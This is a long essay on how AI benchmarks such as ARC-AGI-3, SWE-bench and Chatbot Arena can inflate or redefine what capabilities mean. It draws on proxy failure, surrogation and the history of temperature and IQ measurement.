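A machine that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 earns 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game a machine that finished only the first level, at human speed, would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, so it was failing nearly every level, not just playing slowly.

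Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, and by July the best confirmed score on the games held back for testing was 7.78 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Sol. But that same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) reported almost perfect results on the public games with existing models. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model receives and retains. Theirs had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan.

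The foundation had already excluded the public games and any harness made for ARC from its official leaderboard, because a score achieved with such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. In one of the foundation's own trials, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

The argument then turned to general-purpose features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning between moves. The score tripled when the model kept that reasoning and could condense long histories. The foundation now publishes one result from its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and another from its Provider Adapter, which also uses the developer's own memory features.

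| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this was wrong, at least for the best models, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

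People remain far more efficient by other measures, such as cost. The adapter run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, excluding small bonuses. The score does not reflect this difference because it counts moves in the game, not the computation between them.

### Whether ARC changed its definition

The foundation has changed its wording twice. The 2019 version described intelligence as a matter of degree and set no level that counted as AGI. The 2025 version defined AGI as the point at which no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for machines. By 2026 the definition was the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which restored efficiency as a criterion.

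The tests changed more than the concept did. Counting the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar game is closer to the 2019 definition than counting solved puzzles, because actions are a form of experience, which the definition includes. This count still leaves out priors, which for a language model include most of what people have written. Adding dollar costs moved the test towards a different kind of efficiency, although Chollet had said in 2019 that a fuller measure might include computing and energy.

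By the working test, general intelligence has not been redefined to fit the benchmark. The foundation announced that Astra had met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3 and in the same article declined to call it AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It had also published in advance what would end the search, which nobody did for chess. That weakens the suspicion that the goalposts were moved, although *ARC-AGI-3* does call the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target".

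Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas. If most people also find its tasks hard, the test will no longer consist of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and the foundation will have changed its definition too.

### Definitions made for scoring

Other groups first defined AGI and then divided the definition into parts they could score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and storing long-term memories, from the psychology of human intelligence testing and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

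The equal weights are a choice, and a total can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90 per cent and still be crippled by amnesia. They also warn about workarounds that hide a missing ability, such as using a very long input in place of memory. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's score rose by 37 points when the surrounding software managed its memory. Whether to credit the model with those points depends on whether memory has to be part of the model.

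*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, treats generality and performance as separate dimensions. It rates performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median, while "expert" corresponds to the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" to the 99th. The paper's table lists Deep Blue as a virtuoso at a narrow task, which recognizes its skill at chess without calling it generally intelligent. The paper describes what a benchmark for general systems should be like but does not supply one.

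The most easily scored definition of AGI came from a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended on this definition. Profit has little to do with intelligence, so a program that could only trade shares would qualify if it made $100 billion, even though a far more capable system that its owners gave away would not. In October 2025 the companies announced that they would instead rely on the judgement of a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they published no threshold for the panel to use.

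These definitions give different results for the same systems. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI", the lowest of their five levels of general AI. GPT-4, the best model then behind ChatGPT, earned barely a quarter of the marks in *A Definition of AGI*, and OpenAI was far short of the $100 billion in profits required by the profit test. Part of the difference is only in the labels, since Morris and colleagues say that their second level, "competent", is closer to what people usually mean by AGI, and that no public system had reached it. But the profit test differs in substance, because however capable a model became, it would not pass unless customers paid.

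The same difficulty arises with GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. It beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. As EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026, OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks, so the ARC scores did not show whether the model met OpenAI's definition.

### Time horizons and a capabilities index

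Two other measures have become shorthand for how capable AI is, although neither began as a definition of intelligence. METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). People with the relevant skills first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is

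p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls off with length, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A length of time is much easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, which helps explain why journalists and forecasters took it up. It is also easy to misread. METR has cautioned that a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours or do any job that takes a person that long. The horizon for 80 per cent reliability is several times shorter than the usual one. The tasks are mostly self-contained and have results that a program can check, so horizons for other kinds of work may be very different.

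Epoch AI's capabilities index combines dozens of benchmarks because no single benchmark can track models for long. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100 per cent. Epoch jointly estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, and the gap between the two determines the model's expected score. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch acknowledges that the single number hides differences in what models are good at and is meaningful only in comparison with other models. The number also depends on which benchmarks are included, so if most of them test mathematics and code, "capability" on the index will mostly mean ability in those subjects.

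### Objections to scoring generality

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to using benchmarks to measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold whatever the curators happened to collect, and the rest is behind a door leading outside. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and the leading language benchmarks had come to play a similar role. Each is a finite collection that particular people assembled for particular purposes, and no such collection can represent ability in general. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks and studying systems in other ways too, such as auditing them and analysing their errors.

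Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and lets them put off deciding what a system is for. Choosing what counts as intelligence also involves values, and reporting the result as a percentage can hide them. They want researchers to state more specific goals and to involve more kinds of people in choosing them. ARC Prize takes the opposite view, describing its mission as being "a North Star towards AGI".

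People who build scored definitions reply that an unscored one cannot be checked. Without a test, a company can announce AGI whenever it likes, and a sceptic can deny it forever. This argument has some merit, since the zero for long-term memory gave developers a specific weakness to fix, and the foundation discovered it was wrong about efficiency only because it had counted the moves.

Still, the reply is an argument for having tests, which Raji and colleagues do not oppose. It does not show that the meaning of the word should depend on any one total score. The foundation itself did not rely on a total alone. It declined to call Astra AGI partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure how well a system copes with that difference.

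## What the cases share, and how selection changes a concept

Only one of the six cases gives fairly strong evidence that a benchmark changed what a word means, and that change was limited to one research community over a few years. In the table, "inflated" means that scores, or the importance people gave them, rose more than the ability did, while people's idea of the ability stayed the same.

| Capability | Target at the start | What the measure selected | What the word covers now | Evidence of a change | Verdict |
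|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | Conveying the source's meaning in fluent language | Wording close to a human reference | Much the same, though raters long judged single sentences | Weak | Inflated only |
| Recognising objects | Saying what is in a scene | Matching one label per photograph | "Classification" means one label; finding every object is "detection" | Moderate, but the format is older than ImageNet | Partly redefined |
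| Handling long sequences | Reasoning over a long input | Designs that learn well from scratch, often from local clues | For some designers, Arena or retrieval scores | Fairly strong | Redefined in one community |
| Software engineering | Fixes that are correct, thorough and readable | Patches that pass hidden tests | In marketing and some papers, resolving issues | Moderate | Partly redefined, also inflated |
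| Reasoning | Never agreed | Answers that a program can check | Mostly mathematics, science and code | Moderate | Partly redefined |
| General intelligence (ARC) | Learning new skills efficiently | Search, then practice on similar puzzles | Still more than any one score | Weak | Inflated only |

"Partly" covers different situations. In software engineering, the people who build and study the benchmarks kept the wider meaning, while marketers and some researchers did not. Reasoning had no agreed wider meaning, so one can show at most that usage narrowed. Object recognition is the most debatable entry, since one could fairly call "classification" a technical term that never meant more than assigning one label. Chess is missing from the last row because the records support two readings of what people believed before 1997.

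Four processes recur in these cases. Selecting by score weakens the link between score and ability, people start to treat the score as the goal, fields settle on the same few tests, and work that scores badly gets little attention.

### Selection without any gaming

Choosing by score can make a proxy unreliable even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The independent researcher Travis Smith found a small laboratory example in *The Little Scientist* (2026). Smith had a language model write programs that find motifs, short recurring patterns in DNA where particular proteins bind. A quick test on 15 sets of sequences scored each program. A fuller test on 53 sets, with random stretches of the human genome as decoys, measured how well the program really worked.

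Some of the model's agents revised their programs over many rounds against the quick test. In one run the quick score rose to 1.019, while the score on the fuller test went from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. A similar gap appeared without revision, among 197 programs that the model had written in a single attempt without seeing a score. Among the 114 of these that came from one of two prompts, the program with the best quick score did badly on the fuller test. When Smith simulated picking the program with the best quick score from samples of different sizes, the chosen program did worse on the fuller test as the sample grew. The best of all 197 programs on the fuller test, at 0.876, had a middling quick score of 0.802.

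The result depends on one bad program. A larger sample is more likely to contain it, and it wins whenever it is included. The 83 programs from the other prompt included nothing like it, and choosing from more of them gave a better winner. So selection alone can cause the failure, but one task and two pools of programs are too few to show how often it does. The pattern fits the earlier numerical model, in which stricter selection does harm only when a few candidates have enormous gains specific to the test.

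AI companies make the same kind of choice with whole models. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The site estimates each model's strength from a limited number of votes, so each estimate depends partly on luck. A company that tests several variants in private and publishes only the highest estimate will, on average, overstate its model's strength, even if the variants are identical.

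*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena contests involving 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. It also found 10 private variants from Google and none from academic laboratories.

How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

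The researchers also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the error ranges overlap. They do, but identical models can differ only by luck, and a company that publishes only the better score benefits from that luck. The ranges were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they are the usual 95 per cent ranges. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2 standard errors above the mean, so publishing the best of 27 identical copies would add about 20 points. That is much less than 100, but more than the 17 points between those two copies.

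Fresh votes remove luck, as LMArena says, but not a real difference between variants. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may last, because one version may suit Arena voters better. LMArena regards any such gain as a real improvement in the model, which is right only if Arena voters like the same things as the model's other users. The researchers have some evidence that they do not. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

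Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the operators are defending their own leaderboard. LMArena says that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that every developer could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators had not addressed the central issue in their first replies: companies could publish their best result and quietly drop the rest.

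Of the six cases, machine translation shows this process most directly. In the translation experiment, choosing translations by a learned metric often left more errors than choosing them by BLEU. ImageNet is the main counterexample. Statisticians advised locking test data away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed on it for years. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and on ImageNet the ranking of systems held up on new photographs.

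This process can't change what a word means while people still compare the winning program's results with a fuller test. Smith had the fuller test, and so could see that the winning program was bad.

### Treating the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers have studied why people stop distinguishing a measure from what it measures, which is called surrogation. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might track loyalty with a survey. Its managers know that the survey is only an indicator, but after a while some of them make decisions as if a higher score were the same thing as loyalty.

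In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on managerial decisions to test when surrogation happens. They started from the theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead. As they predicted, surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

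The same researchers then asked whether involving managers in the strategy would help. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), managers who chose the strategy surrogated less, but unexpectedly, deliberating about it without choosing it made no detectable difference. A later accounting study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even without a pay incentive. It also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

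None of these experiments involved AI researchers, and they studied company strategy rather than scientific concepts. Researchers publish their disagreements and, unlike most managers, can earn a reputation by showing that a measure is wrong. The experiments make it plausible that AI researchers surrogate, but evidence that they do has to come from their own papers.

Some of that evidence fits well. The reviewer who was suspicious of a translation paper without BLEU scores treated one proxy as a requirement for showing progress, and the writers who called SWE-bench the full engineering workflow treated its tests as the job. The 2013 result also has a parallel in SWE-bench and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose creators wrote about qualities that their tests left out, while people who only read or quoted the scores often did not. People who build a measure have to decide what to leave out,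 which may help them remember that something is missing.

Surrogation explains the translation case less well. For a decade most papers in the field relied on BLEU alone, and the experiments found the most surrogation when people relied on a single measure. Yet "a good translation" kept its meaning. Many researchers may have surrogated in their daily work, but the field still had human ratings and regular published criticism to fall back on. Surrogation is a habit of individuals, so a group's concept can stay the same even when many of its members surrogate.

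### Convergence on a few measures

A habit spreads more easily through a field when everyone uses the same test. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets AI researchers used from 2015 to 2020. Koch's later summary (2023) gives a total of 43,140 papers for that period. Communities working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Researchers often took datasets from other tasks, and a few elite institutions had produced the datasets that dominated the field.

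Borrowing a dataset helps redefine an ability because the borrowers adopt its makers' idea of that ability without having discussed it. GPQA, for example, was made for experiments on supervising AI, and companies later used it in announcements about general ability.

Other counts also show that usage is concentrated, though the figures depend on the method. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 10 per cent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 per cent. In computer vision, the most popular 5 per cent appeared in as many as the other 95 per cent. Older datasets have had longer to collect papers, so it is fairer to compare datasets of the same age. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the equivalent shares were 22 per cent for language and 21 per cent for computer vision. *DataFinder*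 (2023) found that in every field, more than half of the papers using a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, although many robots do not operate on roads.

Convergence on one test lets researchers compare systems, which they can't do when the systems are scored on different tests. The danger is that researchers with only one test don't have to ask how well it matches the ability they care about. If two respected tests rank the same systems differently, researchers have to ask which is closer to that ability, and to answer they need an idea of what the ability is.

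In most sciences, researchers evaluate each other's work through peer review and citation. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* calls this kind of evaluation "organic". In such a system, agreement forms gradually and several values count at once. AI research worked this way before the late 1980s, but the system worked poorly, and periods of hype alternated with disappointment. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA had the authority and money to make shared tasks and automatic scoring the new norm.

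Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews and computational analysis to trace the later dominance of large deep-learning models to that change. They credit it with incredible achievements but say it hindered work on making AI explainable, less harmful and less wasteful of energy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises part of their argument. Several established methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly around 2014, which Koch and Peterson attribute partly to benchmarks that favoured deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing. When high-status publication depends on record accuracy, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

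The argument about incentives is convincing. The history of the abandoned methods is less convincing, because deep learning may have displaced them mostly by working better, and support vector machines had themselves become popular because of their benchmark scores. The case is stronger for values than for methods, because a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy doesn't count the quality of an explanation.

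Translation, object recognition and coding each had a period when one test dominated. Reasoning did not, since developers cited a wide range of tests. The meaning of "reasoning" narrowed anyway, because the most popular tests all had answers that a program could mark. A field can therefore converge on one kind of measure while it keeps adding new ones, and the variety makes the convergence harder to notice.

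### What low scores remove

Some ideas prove useful only years later, for a purpose their inventors never considered. Biologists call the evolutionary equivalent exaptation. For example, bones that worked the jaw in the ancestors of mammals became part of the middle ear. Lotfi and colleagues argue that research dominated by benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax", because researchers may abandon an idea with unimpressive early results before anyone finds its later use. A new approach also has to compete immediately with older methods that researchers have tuned for years.

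Most of their evidence is historical, and the examples are of uneven value.

| Idea | What happened | Does it show a cost of benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks | A Finnish master's thesis contained the core mathematics in 1970; AI researchers took it up in the 1980s | No. By the paper's own dates, the benchmark period began in 1987 |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | Appeared in 1997 and gathered citations slowly for a decade | Possibly, though computers and datasets were also too small |
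| Neural networks in general | Lost attention to support vector machines around 2000 and returned in 2012 | Possibly, but a benchmark also brought them back |
| Generative adversarial networks, which produce images | A reviewer in 2014 doubted that the paper was strong enough | No. The conference accepted it |
| Attention, the basis of the Transformer | Came from translation research and later helped to predict protein structures | No. Translation researchers relied heavily on a single score |

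The return of neural networks complicates the argument. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma. It took striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood to change people's minds, and Wilson thinks this might otherwise have happened many years later. Results on ImageNet led sceptics to take an unfashionable idea seriously, which peer review had not done.

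All five ideas also succeeded in the end, and it is easy, looking back, to find winners that people once neglected. To measure the tax, someone would have to list every idea that researchers dropped in, say, 2000 because of low scores, and count how many would have succeeded with further work. Lotfi and colleagues concede that no one can know this. They compare themselves to conservationists, who can't name the lost species that would have proved essential but still have good reason to protect diversity. They add that the range of topics in AI research has visibly stopped widening, while granting that industry's influence, the price of computing and agreement on methods that work have all contributed.

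The comparison with conservation supports keeping some variety but doesn't show how much, so the proposals are modest. Conferences would run several scoring schemes side by side, so that a new idea with mediocre results could still get in, and would use some randomness in choosing among papers of similar quality.

Several of the six cases contain better evidence than this history does, because somebody also measured the low-scoring system in another way at the time. Systran's translations and the network trained on repainted photographs both did better by other measures than their benchmark scores implied. These results show that a benchmark undervalued each system when it was tested, regardless of how the system fared later.

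Losing such systems affects a concept as well as a technology. While Systran was still competing, people could see a good translation with a low score. Once systems of its kind left the contests, newcomers had less reason to distrust BLEU. In long-sequence research, by contrast, Transformers did badly on the Long Range Arena but succeeded outside it. The conflict between score and usefulness therefore stayed visible, and someone explained it after only about three years.

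Lotfi and colleagues expect benchmarks to do the most harm in areas such as safety and interpretability, where people must decide through discussion what counts as success. In such areas, they warn, benchmarks speed up progress towards "whichever operationalization happens to gain traction first", which is a fair description of redefinition. They contrast these areas with capabilities research, where they think the task itself determines the right answer. That is true of Go, whose rules define winning, but reasoning and general intelligence are capabilities too, and nobody had settled what they were before people built tests for them.

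### One mechanism or several

Biologists, economists and neuroscientists all know of cases in which a measure becomes a less reliable indicator of its target. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, explains these cases. They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect measure creates a pressure that weakens its link to the goal, whether the selection is human or natural. They stress that the failure is often only partial.

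In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth uses their term but asks when such failure happens. The paper examines a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the true value of a situation depends on several features and the proxy depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level.

One of Neth's examples has two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit on resources is

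2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Dividing resources equally gives the highest true value, 6.64, with x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. Maximising the proxy instead pushes y down to 0. Then 2ˣ = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25. Whether this is a failure depends on the starting point. The true value has fallen from 6 for someone who began at x = y = 3, but risen from 4 for someone who began at x = y = 2.

If x is passing tests and y is readable code, a weak coding model can improve overall by optimizing only for tests, while a good one gets worse. A neglected feature doesn't always matter much, either. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Putting everything into y then maximizes both the true value and the proxy. Contest mathematics may have been a similar case, since selecting for it was part of a process that led to real theorems.

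Neth concludes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for proxy failure is both too weak and too strong. It allows cases in which the true value never falls, and it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, where a proxy can also fail. A pressure towards failure may well be universal, as John and colleagues argue, but how much damage it does depends on the limits and trade-offs of each case.

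Their theory covers selection by score and the loss of low scorers, which are two descriptions of the same process. Convergence on one test strengthens the selection pressure because more decisions then depend on that test. Surrogation differs in that it can change a manager's idea of the goal without changing how the proxy relates to it. For example, a manager can confuse a survey with loyalty even if the survey still tracks loyalty perfectly.

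Redefinition also raises the question of whose goal counts. A company that wants the top place in Chatbot Arena succeeds even if its model gets there by suiting the voters' tastes. The proxy has failed only for users who wanted a better model. If those users come to define "a better model" as whichever one leads the Arena, the proxy no longer fails for anyone. In Neth's notation, the true value was x + y, and redefinition replaces it with x. Pressure on the proxy, however strong, does not cause that replacement by itself. Neth mentions a closer parallel to redefinition, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple metric replaces people's richer values.

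Selection and redefinition are therefore best understood as separate steps. Selection creates a gap between score and ability. People then stop noticing the gap because the score is easier to think about, the people they talk to all use it too, and the systems that would have made the gap visible are gone.

### Why the outcomes differed

The cases differ most clearly in whether people outside the benchmark kept judging the ability. BLEU was dominant for longer than any other measure that replaced human judgement, but WMT's raters kept reading translations, and the older meaning survived. Software engineering had equally good judges in the maintainers who accept or reject code every day. But for about two years hardly anyone asked them about benchmark patches, and meanwhile the narrower meaning spread through marketing. Reasoning outside mathematics has no obvious judge.

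Ownership mattered as well. The ARC Prize Foundation took its definition of intelligence from Chollet, one of its founders, and runs the tests itself, so it could announce that a model had beaten the test and was still not AGI. OpenAI had a more mixed role with SWE-bench Verified, which it helped create, competed on, audited and finally abandoned. Nobody owns the word "reasoning", so each company chooses which tests to put under that heading, and no organisation has the authority to tell it that it chose wrongly. But ownership doesn't guarantee that a definition will stay close to the original concept. OpenAI and Microsoft fully owned their profit-based definition of AGI, which was further from intelligence than any of the others.

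The effect of replacing a benchmark quickly is less clear. New questions reduce contamination, so frequent replacement should limit score inflation, but it does not obviously stop a benchmark from redefining the capability it measures. BLEU lasted about twenty years without redefining translation, while the strongest sign of redefinition came from the Long Range Arena after only a few years. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of speed from that of outside judges, particularly because expert judgement is slow to collect and quick replacement tends to leave less time for it. METR, for example, published its study of whether maintainers would accept patches from SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, a month after OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

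## When a changed definition is an improvement: temperature and IQ

Redefinition can be an improvement, though it has mostly looked like a loss so far. People once judged how hot things were by touch. Physicists now define temperature through a theory of heat engines, far removed from what a hand can feel, and nobody wants to go back to judging it by touch. Psychologists changed the meaning of "intelligence" in the early twentieth century, also through a measuring instrument, and people still disagree about whether that was an improvement.

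### Concepts as procedures

Operationalism, which goes back to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, could be used to defend every redefinition. It holds that a concept is nothing more than the procedure that measures it, so nothing else can be lost when the procedure changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new ones and decide what their readings meant. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

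Bridgman's main example was length. A carpenter measures a plank by laying a ruler along it, while an astronomer measures the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, these are two concepts and should have two names. He thought scientists could keep using one name for convenience if the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both worked.

The standard objection to operationalism is that it implies two different procedures can never measure the same thing. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained in 1966 that science would end up with endless kinds of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple, unified account of the world. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that operationalism also makes every measure valid by definition, so questions about construct validity make sense only if the concept means more than the test. Bridgman himself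 later said that his slogan, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far".

He was right, though, that people extend concepts into new territory without checking that they still apply. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns hot enough to boil the mercury in a thermometer and melt its glass. He used pieces of clay, which shrink when they get very hot, and counted degrees of shrinkage upwards from red heat. A strict operationalist would call this a new concept with its own scale, but people wanted to know what Wedgwood's degrees meant in Fahrenheit. His conversion put one furnace at 21,877°F.

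The chemist John Daniell didn't believe the converted figures. Silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as chemists knew from ruining silver crucibles, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat. This objection relied on ordinary knowledge of fires and fuel. The word "temperature" already had enough meaning for people to challenge a way of measuring it, even where no accepted thermometer worked.

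### How thermometers corrected one another

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists got from sensations to a theoretical temperature scale. NYU course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of the measurements.

Touch is a reasonable but inconsistent guide to heat. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from iced water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. People came to trust early thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with touch, with the liquid rising near a fire and falling in snow. They could then use thermometers to correct judgments made by touch.

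Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. Suppose three thermometers contain mercury, alcohol and water, and each reads 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Testing which is right is circular. A thermometer lets someone infer a temperature X from something visible, such as the height Y of a liquid, by a rule X = f(Y). To check the rule by experiment, they would need to know both X and Y, but the only way to know X is to use a thermometer.

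The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem in 1772 by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should reach. When the calculated temperature was 40 on his scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he favoured mercury. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

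In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, since a thing can have only one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340, so Regnault used air for high temperatures. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove one correct. A thermometer containing a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320.

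William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance. Imagine a perfect heat engine that takes in heat Q₁ at a hot place, gives out heat Q₂ at a cold place, and wastes nothing through friction. In 1854 Kelvin defined the ratio of the two temperatures as

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

Nobody can build such an engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the same temperature. Kelvin and James Joule estimated how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening and measuring how much they cooled. That measurement also required a thermometer, so their method was still circular.

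The way out, which the NYU notes credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, was to start with a slightly wrong thermometer and correct it repeatedly. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is the gas's small departure from the ideal. At standard pressure, φ is about 0.001173 × (T₀/T)³, with T₀ the temperature of melting ice. The difficulty is that φ depends on T, the quantity they were trying to find.

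Suppose the gas takes up exactly twice the volume it had in melting ice, at 273.15 kelvin. Ignoring φ gives 2 × 273.15 = 546.30. Putting 546.30 into the formula for φ and solving the gas law again gives 545.74. Repeating this step changes the answer by only about 0.0002. The uncorrected reading was wrong, but accurate enough to use in calculating its own error. Chang compares this to looking through scratched glasses and seeing the scratches on them.

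He calls the process epistemic iteration. Each round starts by accepting the existing standard and then uses it to find its faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that the circle looks hopeless only to someone who insists on a starting point with no assumptions. Success requires that the corrections keep shrinking and that different gases end up at the same value, and either condition could have failed.

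### Intelligence as what the tests test

Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) contains the best-known operational definition in psychology: "Intelligence is what the tests test." People usually leave out his qualification that this was a narrow definition and a starting point, to be used "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Boring also wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

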